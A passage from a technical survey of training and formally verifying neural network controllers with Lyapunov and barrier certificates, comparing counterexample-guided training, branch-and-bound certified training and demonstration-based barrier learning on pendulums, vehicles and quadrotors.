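x̂′ = f(x̂, u) + O(x̂, y − m(x̂)) − O(x̂, 0).

Here m(x̂) is the reading the robot would get if the estimate x̂ were exact, and O is a third network, which turns the difference y − m(x̂) into a correction. If the estimate is exact, the difference is zero, the two O terms cancel, and the estimate stays exact. The controller receives both x̂ and y.

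A proof for such a robot has to cover every combination of true state and estimation error in the region. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the pair (x, x̂ − x) as one larger state and apply the same condition to it. This doubles the number of variables, from two to four for the pendulum and from four to eight for the lidar quadrotor, whose task does not depend on its horizontal position.

### The loss

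At a state x with next state x′, the training loss is

L(x) = ReLU( min( ReLU(F(x)) + c₀H(x′), ρ − V(x) ) ).

- F(x) = V(x′) − (1 − κ)V(x) is positive when V falls by less than the required fraction κ.
- H(x′) is the distance by which the next state lies outside the box B, added up over all axes.
- c₀ is a positive constant that sets how much leaving the box counts relative to a failure of V to fall.
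- ρ − V(x) is positive inside the region that training is trying to certify, and zero or negative outside it.

The minimum is zero or less if either of its terms is. A state therefore has no loss if it meets both requirements or if it lies outside the region. For the one-dimensional robot with the weak controller u = −0.5x, V = x², κ = 0.01, ρ = 0.9 and the box |x| ≤ 2, H is zero at all three states in the table.

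| State x | F(x) | ρ − V(x) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.072 | 0.260 | 0.072 |
| 0.94 | 0.099 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 1.5 | 0.253 | −1.350 | 0 |

The gradient passes only through the smaller of the two terms. At 0.8 that term is F, so training improves the controller or reshapes V until V falls. At 0.94 it is ρ − V, so training raises V until the state is outside the region, even though a stronger push from the motor would have met the condition. Training can therefore remove violations near the edge by shrinking the region instead of improving the controller.

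A second term counteracts this. Yang and colleagues choose a set of candidate states xᵢ that they want the region to include, and add

Σ ReLU(V(xᵢ)/ρ − 1),

which is positive for each candidate outside the region and zero for those inside. The candidates have to surround the goal on all sides, but if they are scattered irregularly they pull the region in conflicting directions. The team takes them from a single level set of the LQR controller's own Lyapunov function. Once the region has reached a reasonable size, new candidates can come from just outside its edge.

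### One round of training

Each round runs as follows:

1. Sample points on the surface of the box B, and use PGD to move them along the surface to where V is lowest.
2. Set ρ to γ times the lowest value found, with γ above 1.
3. Sample random states inside B, and use PGD to move them to where the loss L is largest.
4. Add these states to the data set, which keeps the states from all earlier rounds.
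5. Adjust all the networks by gradient descent on the whole data set for several passes.

With γ = 1, the region would be the largest level set that fits inside the box, as in the older methods. A larger γ lets the region extend to the sides of the box. For the robot in the square, V is 1 at the middle of each side and 2 at the corners, so γ = 2 covers everything but the four corner points. To make training easier, the team starts with a small box and gradually enlarges it.

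The loss in step 5 has two further terms. The first is proportional to the average size of the observer's one-step prediction errors on random states. Without it, training easily diverges. The second is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. Smaller weights make a network's output change less steeply with its input, which should tighten the verifier's bounds. This second term is the only part of the loss intended to help the verifier rather than to remove violations, and Yang and colleagues do not report how much it helps.

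### The final proof

After training, alpha-beta-CROWN searches for the largest ρ for which it can prove the condition. It starts with the value used in training. If that proof succeeds, it multiplies ρ by a fixed factor until a proof fails; otherwise, it divides ρ by that factor until one succeeds. It then repeatedly tests the midpoint between the largest ρ that passed and the smallest that failed, until the two are close together. This works because the condition covers fewer states when ρ is smaller, so a certificate valid for one ρ is valid for every smaller ρ.

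F is close to zero around the goal, so loose bounds cannot determine its sign there. The team therefore changed the branch-and-bound procedure to favour cuts that pass through the goal.

| Robot | Variables in the proof | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, full state | 2 | 33 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 seconds |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 94 seconds |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane, full state | 6 | 1.1 hours |
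| Quadrotor in a vertical plane, lidar | 8 | 8.9 hours |

These networks are very small. Both quadrotor controllers have two layers of eight neurons and a quadratic certificate. The lidar quadrotor's box is also narrow, covering heights within 0.1 metres of the target. In simulation, the same controller steadied the quadrotor from most of the tested states in the box, including many outside the certified region.

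### Two mistakes behind published proofs

Yang and colleagues compared their verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, with the mixed-integer verifier from a 2023 method by Wu, Clark and colleagues, on networks trained with that method. On a cart that balances a pole, alpha-beta-CROWN took 129 seconds and the older verifier took 448. On a planar aircraft with six state variables, the times were 217 and 1,935 seconds. On the pendulum, the older verifier was slightly faster because most of alpha-beta-CROWN's running time was startup.

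While running the aircraft comparison, they found a mistake in the older code. The proof was supposed to cover every state whose largest coordinate is between 0.1 and 1 in absolute value, which is the whole box except for a tiny cube around the goal. The code applied the lower limit to the smallest coordinate instead of the largest, so it skipped every state in which any of the six variables was within 0.1 of zero. These states make up 47% of the box, and every path to the goal passes through some of them.

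Yang and colleagues reproduced the published results with the faulty code. Wu's team then corrected the code, but the corrected version could not complete training on the full region. The solver's result was correct for the problem it was given, but the programmers had specified the region incorrectly.

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a different mistake in Chang's code. For the vehicle that follows a circular path, the code forces the steering to zero when the vehicle is exactly on course. A vehicle that stops steering leaves the circle, so this controller cannot keep it at the goal. A certificate of convergence to that goal is therefore meaningless, whatever the solver reports about V elsewhere.

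### Whether a cheap search is enough

Yang and colleagues conclude that PGD finds good enough counterexamples for training, and that the computationally intensive verifier is needed only at the end. Their successful proofs support this for the robots they tried. But they did not also train the same networks on counterexamples from an exact solver, so they cannot say whether this would have led to a larger region or fewer rounds.

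*Neural-NPV Control* (2026) takes the same approach for robots whose dynamics depend on a changing parameter. It uses PGD to search over states and parameters together, stores the worst cases, and enlarges the certified region in a second stage.

In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data*, Hu, Liu and Wang keep the exact solver and supplement PGD with two other searches. One trains a network to turn random numbers into states with large violations. The other moves a swarm of points towards the worst states that any of them has found. It requires no gradients, so it still works where the gradient is nearly zero.

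Close to the goal, dReal's bounds always include zero, so the solver cannot decide whether the condition holds. Hu and colleagues therefore exclude a small ball around the goal from the solver's check and analyse the robot there with a linear approximation, which requires an upper limit on the curvature of the dynamics. They use the largest curvature found at densely sampled points as this limit, so this part of the proof depends on sampling.

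*Hyperlyve* (2026) argues for an exact verifier fast enough to run in every round. The verifier handles certificates built from ReLU networks and returns only real counterexamples, drawn from across the whole region. It also ends training as soon as the certificate is valid, whereas with PGD alone the engineer has to guess when the search has failed often enough to justify a proof attempt. The loop still uses a local search to move each counterexample to the worst violation nearby, because a larger violation gives a stronger training signal.

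### Sampling on both sides of the stability boundary

Counterexample-guided training usually needs a good starting point, such as an LQR controller or one trained on rewards. Li and colleagues, most of the team that later wrote the alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial, replace this starting point with a separate first stage of training. It is based on a theorem by Vladimir Zubov about the function

W(x) = tanh( a ∫₀^∞ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt ),

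where x(t) is the robot's path from the starting state x, measured from the goal, and a and p are positive constants. The integral adds up how far the robot is from the goal over all future time. If the robot settles at the goal, the integral is finite and W is below 1. If it never settles, the integral is infinite and W is 1. The states with W below 1 are therefore exactly the region of attraction, whereas an ordinary Lyapunov function may certify only part of it.

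Training fits a network V to W. Computing W directly would require simulating each run until it settled, so the program simulates only a short stretch and uses V's estimate for the rest. About 50 steps of one millisecond each are often enough. Labelling still takes no human work, but each label now requires a short simulation.

The choice of training states matters just as much. Training only on states outside the estimated region makes it collapse towards the goal, while states from inside alone do nothing to enlarge it. Uniform sampling does not give a good mix in higher dimensions. For the cart with a pole, the final region fills less than 1% of the training box, so nearly every random state falls outside. Li and colleagues use PGD to move one batch of points to where V is below a threshold just under 1, and another to where V is almost exactly 1. They also simulate runs from inside the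 estimated region and enlarge the box to contain every state the successful runs pass through.

The second stage is the usual loop of PGD and retraining, with only the worst violations kept in the data set. During verification, if the verifier finds a counterexample near the edge of the region, it shrinks the region to exclude that state and continues. The boxes it has already proved remain valid, so the team avoids Yang's repeated proofs at different levels.

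On the pendulum with a strong motor, the certified region was about 42 times as large as with Yang's method and six times as large as with the best earlier method. The proof took less than 4 seconds, compared with about 25 minutes for dReal. For the cart with a pole, the proof took 21 hours, and dReal returned no answer.

Li and colleagues also report a quadrotor region 150,000 times larger than the previous best, but they tested that region only with PGD. They proved that the quadrotor never leaves a smaller set, which took 58 hours, but not that it reaches its goal. For a three-dimensional quadrotor with 12 state variables, a longer PGD search often still found violations after training, although more than a million simulated runs all reached the goal. A controller can work in every test and still lack a valid certificate, because a violation of the certificate's condition at some state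 does not mean that the robot fails from that state.

### Adversarial and random training states

Li and colleagues also trained with parts of their method removed. The table gives the success rates for the cart with a pole.

| Training | Proof succeeds | PGD finds no violation | Simulated runs reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages, random states in the first | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First stage only | 0% | 0% | 100% |
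| Counterexamples only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both stages | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The six-variable quadrotor gave the same results, except that the team could not complete a full proof for it. Of the experiments on these methods, this one most directly tests whether counterexamples make a controller provable. After the first stage, the controller already passed every simulated test, but its certificate was never valid. Training on counterexamples raised the rate of successful proofs from 0% to 100% without changing the simulation results, so testing the controller's behaviour alone would not have shown the improvement.

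Training on counterexamples alone achieved nothing here, which fits the view that counterexamples need a good starting point. This result doesn't show that Yang's method fails, because Yang and colleagues supplied such a starting point by other means. The first row shows that random states are a poor choice for the first stage, but it isn't a comparison of random states with counterexamples, because that version also trained on counterexamples in its second stage.

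A direct comparison would run the second stage twice, once with counterexamples and once with the same number of random states. Li and colleagues did not do this, and neither did Chang's or Yang's team. Counterexamples should work better than random states where violations occupy thin regions of the state space, but nobody has measured how much better for a given amount of computing.

### Disturbances and a region 78 times larger

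All these proofs assume that nothing pushes the robot except its own motors and the forces in the model. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak allow for an unknown disturbance d at every step. Their certificate has to satisfy

V(x′) − V(x) ≤ β²‖d‖² − ‖x‖²

for every state in the region and every disturbance up to a fixed size. V may now rise, but only by an amount that the disturbance accounts for. Adding up the inequality over a whole run, and using the fact that V is never negative, gives

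Σ‖x‖² ≤ β² Σ‖d‖² + V(x₀),

where x₀ is the starting state. The total deviation from the goal is therefore limited by the total disturbance. A second condition requires that no allowed disturbance can push the robot out of the region. PGD searches over states and disturbances together, so a counterexample is now a state along with the push that causes trouble there.

They tested the method on a simulated pendulum whose motor was barely strong enough to hold it horizontal, with disturbances of up to a tenth of the motor's limit. Their baseline used linear matrix inequalities, a standard type of constraint that computers can solve very quickly. To use them, they had to replace the sine in the pendulum's equation and the cut-off at the motor's limit with simple bounds, which allow for many forces that cannot occur. The areas below are in units of angle times angular speed.

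| Controller and certificate | Proof method | Certified area | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | about 2 seconds |
| Original | alpha-beta-CROWN | 8.2 | 9 minutes |
| Original controller, trained certificate | alpha-beta-CROWN | 10.8 | 33 minutes |
| Both trained | alpha-beta-CROWN | 12.5 | 26 minutes |

The final area is 78 times the baseline, mostly because of the better verifier. The first two rows use the same controller and certificate, so the 51-fold increase between them comes entirely from the verifier. Training then enlarged the area by a factor of 1.52, and changing the controller as well as the certificate accounts for a factor of only 1.16 of that. In a second experiment, where the motor's real torque could differ from the commanded torque by up to 25%, the area grew tenfold in total, with a factor of 1.35 from training.

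The training loss weights uniformly sampled states and states found by PGD equally. Junnarkar and colleagues did not train on either kind alone, so we cannot attribute even the factor of 1.52 specifically to the adversarial states.

Verification also took almost three times as long after joint training as before it, and in the second experiment the time rose from 21 to 96 minutes. This is partly because the original certificate was a quadratic function and the trained one contains a neural network. Before training, alpha-beta-CROWN could verify the whole area in which PGD found no violations. Afterwards, PGD found none in an area of 13.1, of which alpha-beta-CROWN could verify 12.5. Junnarkar and colleagues attribute the difference to looser bounds on the more complicated certificate. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues recommend including the certified bounds in the training loss to make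 the trained networks easier to verify.

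## Quadrotor controllers and certificates trained on regions instead of points

A counterexample is a single state, but a verifier must prove the stability condition for a whole box of states at once. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, argue that this mismatch makes controllers trained on counterexamples slow to verify, because the training removes violations at individual states without tightening the certified bounds that the verifier later computes. Their method, CT-BaB (certified training with branch-and-bound), trains directly on those bounds.

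### Loose bounds on a controller that works

If the earlier one-dimensional robot, x′ = 1.1x + 0.1u, runs its motor at full force (u = −1) from a state x between 0.5 and 0.9, its next state is 1.1x − 0.1. The state therefore changes by 0.1x − 0.1, which lies between −0.05 and −0.01. The robot moves towards the goal from every one of these states, so no falsifier could find a counterexample.

Plain interval arithmetic, the simplest way to compute a certified bound, cannot prove this because it keeps only the range of each quantity. Here x lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and x′ between 0.45 and 0.89, so the upper bound on the change x′ − x is 0.89 − 0.5 = +0.39. The change could reach that value only if x were 0.9 and 0.5 at once.

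Splitting the interval tightens the bound. On an interval from a to b, the bound is 1.1b − 0.1 − a, which is negative only if the width b − a is less than 0.1(1 − b). An interval that starts at 0.5 can be 0.045 wide, but one that ends at 0.9 must be narrower than 0.01. A proof therefore needs at least 17 intervals if their widths vary, and at least 41 if they are all equal.

The linear bounds in alpha-beta-CROWN avoid this failure. Li and colleagues explain in their tutorial that these bounds are exact for linear steps and keep track of how quantities depend on each other. The verifier therefore simplifies 1.1x − 0.1 − x to 0.1x − 0.1, which is at most −0.01 on the whole interval. The bounds become loose only when the expression is nonlinear.

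With V = x², for example, the verifier has to bound x′² − x², which it can do by replacing x′² with the straight line through its end points and x² with its tangent at 0.7. This gives an upper bound of 0.074x − 0.0445, which reaches +0.022 at x = 0.9, although V falls by at least 0.018 everywhere on the interval. Splitting the interval at 0.7 gives upper bounds of −0.031 and −0.008 on the two parts. Both are negative, so one split completes the proof.

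The bounds also depend on the weights, so two networks with identical outputs can have different bounds. Suppose part of a network computes 10·ReLU(x) − 10·ReLU(x). Its output is always zero, so it never causes a counterexample. But the verifier bounds each ReLU separately, using an upper line for the first and a lower line for the second. For x between −1 and 1, even the best choice of lines gives an upper bound of 5. With weights of 0.1 instead of 10, the bound would be 0.05. Training on certified bounds can favour the smaller weights, but training on individual states cannot, because both sets of weights give the same loss at every state. Yang and colleagues' penalty on large weights also shrinks them, but it applies to every weight, whether or not that weight loosens a bound.

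### Boxes as training examples

CT-BaB uses the same kinds of network and the same stability condition as Yang and colleagues, and essentially the same measure of violation, g(x), which is positive wherever the condition fails. For a box D, the program computes a certified upper bound ḡ(D) on g over the whole box. If ḡ(D) is zero or less, D contains no counterexample. Every step of this computation is differentiable, so training can adjust the weights to lower the bound. The bound is the box's label, and producing it takes only computing time.

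Training runs as follows:

1. Divide the region of interest B into a grid of boxes, typically tens of thousands, that cover B without overlapping.
2. Compute ḡ for each box, and run PGD inside the box to find its worst state.
3. Adjust all the networks to reduce the loss.
4. After each pass through the data, halve every box whose bound is still positive. To choose the cut, try each axis and take the one that gives the two halves the lowest total loss.
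5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until training has proved nearly all the boxes, then run alpha-beta-CROWN on the result.

The loss is the average over all boxes of

ReLU(ḡ(D) + ε) + λ·ReLU(g(x_D) + ε),

plus a term for the size of the region. Here x_D is the worst state that PGD found in D, and ε is a safety margin of 0.0001.

Shi and colleagues keep some counterexample training in the new method through the PGD term, because it removes most counterexamples early and leaves the bound term to make the result provable. The PGD term also acts on boxes that training has not yet proved, which the final verifier may still prove with further splits if they contain no counterexamples. The term's weight λ is only 0.0001, and Shi and colleagues do not report a run without it, so its contribution is unknown.

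The size term prevents training from removing violations by shrinking the region. The program draws random states from B and measures the share inside the region. While that share is below a target, training lowers V at the states outside. The target is 60% to 90% for the pendulum and the path-following vehicle with full state information, and 10% for the other systems. It is the only setting that Shi and colleagues tuned for each system. Unlike Yang and colleagues' version, this term needs no LQR controller.

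Splitting boxes during training concentrates the work where the bounds are loosest. In the one-dimensional example, varying the widths reduced the number of intervals from 41 to 17. If the same reduction held along all six axes of a quadrotor's state space, the number of boxes would fall from 4.8 billion to 24 million. A box already proved during training can fail again when the weights change, and the program then splits it further.

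When training ends, up to 6% of the boxes still have positive bounds. By default, alpha-beta-CROWN would start from the undivided region and probably divide it differently than training did. Shi and colleagues modified it to start from the boxes used in training.

### Faster proofs and larger regions

The table compares CT-BaB with Yang and colleagues' counterexample training. The last column gives the volume of CT-BaB's certified region as a multiple of theirs.

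| System | Variables | Proof time, counterexamples | Proof time, CT-BaB without reusing boxes | Proof time, CT-BaB reusing boxes | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s | 12.4 s | 1.8 s | 2.1× |
| Vehicle, wide steering range | 2 | 39 s | 19.2 s | 3.0 s | 1.1× |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 94 s | 48.8 s | 5.3 s | 2.0× |
| Quadrotor, full state | 6 | 1.1 hours | 144 s | 49 s | 16× |
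| Quadrotor, lidar | 8 | 8.9 hours | over 12 hours | 0.8 hours | 164× |

For the quadrotor with full state information, most of the speedup in verification came from training. The new controller took 144 seconds to verify without the saved boxes, about 27 times less than Yang's, and reusing the boxes cut the time by another factor of three.

For the lidar quadrotor, the shorter verification time depended entirely on reusing the boxes. Without them, the verifier had not finished after 12 hours, while verifying Yang's controller took only 8.9 hours. This comparison disadvantages CT-BaB because its proof had to cover a region 164 times larger. Timing a proof for the new controller on a region as small as Yang's would have isolated the effect of training, but Shi and colleagues did not do this.

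The times for Yang's controllers match those in the earlier paper, and Shi and colleagues do not say whether the hardware was the same. The alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial reports a factor of five for a quadrotor, much smaller than 27 or 80, so the size of the gain seems to depend on the setup.

CT-BaB also worked on the planar aircraft, where the corrected version of Wu's code could not complete training. That proof took 16 seconds.

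In many dimensions, a large increase in a region's volume can mean a much smaller increase in its width. A region with 164 times the volume in eight dimensions is only about 1.9 times as wide along each axis, and one with 16 times the volume in six dimensions is about 1.6 times as wide.

The certified regions are also small compared with the boxes that contain them. The full-state quadrotor's region of interest has a volume of about 5,429, in the mixed units of its six variables, and CT-BaB certified a volume of 54.4, or 1.0% of it. For the lidar quadrotor, the volumes are about 0.000997 and 0.0000011, or 0.11%. Some of the shortfall arises because both quadrotors have quadratic certificates, whose rounded level sets leave out the corners of the box. The quadrotor may also be unable to recover from some states in the box. But the full-state region is also well below the 10% target in its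 training loss.

### Millions of boxes and unreliable runs

The training sets are far larger than those of the counterexample methods. For the full-state quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29.0 million, and for the lidar quadrotor from 44,032 to 20.4 million. The pendulum with a strong motor needed few splits and went from 58,080 boxes to 68,686.

Most of the verifier's work went into the few boxes that training had not proved. For the full-state quadrotor, these were 4.4% of the total, and the verifier processed 154 million boxes to finish the proof, about 120 for each unproved box. For the lidar quadrotor, they were 6% of the total, and the verifier processed 2.7 billion boxes, more than 2,000 for each unproved box.

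CT-BaB therefore moves much of the computing from verification to training:

| System | Method | Training | Verification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, full state | Counterexamples | 8.1 minutes | 1.1 hours | 1.24 hours |
| Quadrotor, full state | CT-BaB | 1.5 hours | 49 seconds | 1.51 hours |
| Quadrotor, lidar | Counterexamples | 7.5 minutes | 8.9 hours | 9.02 hours |
| Quadrotor, lidar | CT-BaB | 2.0 hours | 0.8 hours | 2.8 hours |

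The total rose by about a fifth for the full-state quadrotor, in exchange for the larger region, but fell by more than two-thirds for the lidar quadrotor.

These figures describe successful runs. Li and colleagues, whose team includes two of CT-BaB's developers, later ran CT-BaB and Yang's method five times with different random starts while testing their own two-stage method. CT-BaB succeeded in four of five runs on the full-state quadrotor and only one of five on the cart with a pole. Yang's method succeeded in all five quadrotor runs. A quadrotor run counted as successful if PGD found no violation, even without a proof. On average, CT-BaB's quadrotor region was still 19 times larger than Yang's. On the path-following vehicle, however, Yang's regions were larger on average, contrary to the results Shi and colleagues reported.

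### Barrier certificates whose training loss is the proof

If CT-BaB reached a bound of zero or less on every box, its training would already be a proof, because the boxes cover the whole region. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) takes training to that point, so it needs no separate verifier. The method certifies a system whose motion ẋ = f(x) is given, and doesn't train a controller. If a robot has a controller, f already includes it.

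The engineer specifies a set of initial states and a set of unsafe states, and a network B has to satisfy three conditions:

- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state.
- ∇B(x)·f(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

B has the opposite sign to the barrier function h in the first section, and the last condition applies only on the boundary B = 0. The system cannot cross this boundary into the unsafe set because B is decreasing at every point on it.

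The program represents a region as a zonotope, which consists of a centre point plus any combination of fixed directions, each with a weight between −1 and 1. A box is the simplest example. A linear network layer turns one zonotope exactly into another. For a nonlinear layer, the program computes a slightly larger zonotope that contains every possible output. The loss then penalises three bounds:

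- the lower bound of B on the unsafe set, if it is not above zero by a small margin;
- the upper bound of B on the initial set, if it is positive;
- the upper bound of ∇B·f on each piece of the surface B = 0, if it is not below zero by a small margin.

The surface B = 0 moves whenever the weights change, so the program has to find it again in every round. It repeatedly splits the state space and discards the pieces where B provably has no zero. Smaller pieces give tighter bounds but take longer. When the total loss reaches zero, all three conditions hold everywhere in their regions, and training stops.

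Kranzlmüller and colleagues compared their method with two tools that use counterexamples. FOSSIL, described in *Fossil 2.0* (2023), runs the counterexample-guided loop with a general-purpose logic solver as its verifier, and can also train a controller at the same time. SynNBC, from *Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Continuous Systems* by Zhao, Qi and colleagues, uses a similar loop, but its networks have a special structure, and it proves that an expression cannot be negative by writing it as a sum of squares. This limits it to polynomial dynamics.

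The table gives average times and success rates over ten random starts, for five of the 13 test systems.

| Dynamics | Variables | Set-based training | FOSSIL | SynNBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 8 | 1.0 s, 100% | 47.7 s, 80% | 25.6 s, 100% |
| Linear | 6 | 3.1 s, 100% | 12.2 s, 70% | 6.3 s, 100% |
| Nonpolynomial | 9 | 1.1 s, 100% | 1.6 s, 100% | not applicable |
| Polynomial | 3 | 2.1 s, 100% | 0.5 s, 100% | 1.2 s, 100% |
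| Nonpolynomial, with an exponential | 2 | 19.0 s, 100% | 0.1 s, 100% | not applicable |

Of the three tools, only set-based training succeeded in every run on all 13 systems. FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13, although Kranzlmüller and colleagues describe it as consistently slower. They ran FOSSIL on a more powerful computer because it would not install on their own, so small differences in time mean little.

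The success rate also depended on choosing the right network and splitting scheme for each system. With other choices, success on the system with an exponential ranged from 0% to 90%.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues conclude that their method scales well with the number of variables. However, for every system with four or more variables in this comparison, the network was a single linear layer, so B was linear and the surface B = 0 was flat. In separate tests on a four-variable system, the single linear layer always produced a valid certificate, while networks with hidden layers did so in 30% to 90% of runs, depending on the network and the splitting scheme. The experiments show that the method can quickly find a flat boundary in nine dimensions if one exists, but they don't show that it can train a curved one there.

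### New training points from unproved boxes

Unproved boxes can also guide training on points. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Knoedler and colleagues, 2024) trains a barrier function for systems whose controller has not yet been chosen. At each state, at least one allowed action must satisfy the barrier condition.

Training starts with uniformly spaced states. Every 20 passes through the data, a verifier divides the state space into boxes and keeps splitting those it cannot verify, down to a minimum size. The program then adds the centre of each box that is still unverified to the training data and computes its loss with a formula.

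Wang and colleagues call these centres counterexamples, but some may satisfy the condition. Their verifier bounds the network, its gradient and the robot's motion separately, then combines the worst values as if the three were independent. The same kind of looseness produced +0.39 in the one-dimensional example. If a box fails for this reason, its centre marks where the proof is difficult, but training on that state does not directly tighten the bound over the box.

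On a simulated pendulum with a network of 36 hidden neurons, the whole procedure took 1,214 seconds and ended in a proof. When the team used a logic solver to find counterexamples instead, with the same loss, the procedure reached its round limit after 5,312 seconds without a proof. The solver took 1.34 seconds per counterexample, while the box method took 0.004 seconds per centre point because one pass returns centres from all over the state space.

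Training on the original 100,000 states alone left visible violations after 200 passes. The team then added the centres and resumed training, and the proof succeeded after 240 passes. They did not compare this with continued training on the original data alone or with the same number of random states added, so some of the improvement may have come from longer training.

The proof also requires guaranteed bounds on the robot's motion. Wang and colleagues allow these to come from either a mathematical expansion or sampling, but with sampling the guarantee depends on the quality of the samples.

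### Limits on the number of state variables

Splitting the state space becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. CT-BaB's starting grid for the full-state quadrotor has about six intervals per axis. For a three-dimensional quadrotor with 12 state variables, the same grid would contain about 2.2 billion boxes. Shi and colleagues tested systems with at most eight variables and name this as a limitation. They suggest also splitting the ranges of neurons inside the network. Wang and colleagues report that the memory and time needed for their verification grow exponentially with the number of variables.

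Training on counterexamples does not have this problem, because PGD needs no grid. Li and colleagues' two-stage method produced a far larger quadrotor region than the previous best, CT-BaB's, but they did not fully prove it. They did complete a proof for the cart with a pole, where their region was about 330 times larger than CT-BaB's. That proof took 21 hours, while Shi and colleagues report 2.7 seconds for CT-BaB's. The two methods use different forms of the stability condition, so the proof times are only roughly comparable.

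For systems with two variables, counterexample training did not make the proofs slow. The region that Li and colleagues verified for the pendulum with a strong motor was larger than CT-BaB's, and the proof took only seconds. The objection that counterexamples leave bounds loose therefore matters mainly for larger systems, where the verifier cannot make up for loose bounds by splitting. Neither team reports starting CT-BaB from the controller that the first stage of the two-stage method produces.

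*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) enlarges the certified region without retraining, but likewise leaves systems with more variables to future work.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark consisting of a quadrotor controller and Lyapunov function trained with CT-BaB. The alpha-beta-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. This removes the sines and cosines from the problem, but a proof then applies to the approximation rather than to the original equations.

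## Safe and unsafe labels inferred from demonstrations

In set-based training and the other barrier methods of the previous section, an engineer defines the unsafe states. For many tasks nobody can write that definition down. It is hard, for example, to give a formula for when following a car becomes tailgating. People can instead mark failures by hand, for example on camera images, or record safe driving. But the recordings contain no unsafe states, and safe states alone cannot train a barrier function. The constant function h = 1 is positive at every recorded state and never decreases, so it meets every condition there yet labels no state unsafe. Training also needs states where h must be negative, and a program has to infer them from the safe recordings.

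### From samples to a region

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, place the unsafe examples around the edge of the demonstrations. An expert controls a robot with known dynamics, and the program records each state xᵢ with the expert's action uᵢ. The region D consists of all states within a distance ε of a recorded one. The program surrounds D with a thin layer and fills the layer with samples of its own. These samples need no actions, so a computer can generate them on a grid. Training then looks for a function h that satisfies

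- h(xᵢ) ≥ γ_safe at expert states well inside D;
- h(xᵢ) ≤ −γ_unsafe at the samples in the layer;
- ∇h(xᵢ)·f(xᵢ, uᵢ) + αh(xᵢ) ≥ γ_dyn at every expert state.

The three γ values are positive margins. Expert states near the edge of D have to meet only the last constraint, the barrier condition. They form a buffer where h can drop from γ_safe to −γ_unsafe without becoming too steep.

The margins extend the constraints from the samples to the states between them. Suppose h is at least 0.1 at a sample and its slope never exceeds 5. Then h cannot reach zero within a distance of 0.02, so one sample settles the sign of h for its whole neighbourhood. An upper limit on a function's slope is called a Lipschitz constant. With L_h as the limit for h, and L_q as the limit for the left side of the barrier condition when the action stays fixed, the samples have to be dense enough that

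ε ≤ γ_safe/L_h, ε ≤ γ_dyn/L_q and ε̄ < γ_unsafe/L_h,

where ε̄ is the largest distance from any state in the layer to the nearest sample there. If all of this holds, h is negative throughout the layer, so the certified set (the states in D and its layer where h ≥ 0) lies inside D. At each state in D, the action from a nearby expert sample satisfies the barrier condition. The robot can therefore stay in the certified set, which is safe as long as D itself contains no unsafe states.

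Robey and colleagues checked these conditions on a robot with two state variables, whose true safe set is every point with both coordinates at most 1. The expert's data form a ring around the origin, with ε = 0.0167. The barrier condition was the hardest to meet. Its margin was 0.01, so its left side could change by at most 0.6 per unit of distance, while the slope of h could be as high as 6. An expert can enlarge this margin by demonstrating how to move away from danger, which makes h rise quickly along the robot's path without making h steeper.

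The certified set was a ring with inner and outer radii of about 0.23 and 0.40. The program had placed its unsafe samples on circles of radius 0.1 and 0.5, but every point on both circles is safe. All the unsafe labels were therefore wrong, but the guarantee still held, because labelling a safe state unsafe only makes the certified set smaller. Robey and colleagues also describe a way to drop the samples in the hole of the ring, since a robot there would have to cross the certified ring before reaching danger.

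In this check, the team used the slope at each sample as the limit for the whole neighbourhood, although the function may be steeper between samples. They built h from 200 fixed cosine functions, whose slopes are easy to bound. For a neural network, the only general method they knew was to estimate how fast the gradient of h changes by sampling it after training, which cannot prove a bound.

### The number of samples

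At a fixed spacing ε, covering a region of width r with d state variables takes on the order of (r/ε)ᵈ samples, so the number grows exponentially with d. If every variable has a range of 1 and each state must have a sample within 1/60 along every axis, which is about the spacing in the example above, one sample can cover a cell 1/30 wide, giving 30 cells per axis.

| State variables | Samples needed |
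|---|---|
| 2 | 900 |
| 3 | 27,000 |
| 4 | 810,000 |
| 6 | 729 million |
| 12 | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ |

An expert who supplied ten labelled states a second, without visiting the same grid cell twice, would need 2.3 years to cover six variables. Halving the grid spacing would multiply that time by 64. Robey and colleagues answer that demonstrations cover only the part of the state space that the task uses. This helps a good deal, since a region half as wide in all six variables needs 64 times fewer samples, but the number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

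The team did not attempt this sampling density in its six-variable test. Two simulated aircraft had to stay at least 0.5 apart, and the training data came from 400 runs of a planner or from people playing a video game. For every starting position shown, a neural barrier function trained on either source kept the aircraft far enough apart. But the team did not check whether the sampling conditions were met, and the unsafe samples came from the known distance rule, so the test provides little evidence about inferred labels.

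*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) considers monotone systems, in which a larger starting state always leads to larger later states. Verifying a barrier function for such a system takes only a finite number of checks near its boundary, and the amount of data need not grow exponentially. A swinging pendulum isn't monotone, because two pendulums released at different angles keep overtaking each other.

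### Bounded violations instead of dense data

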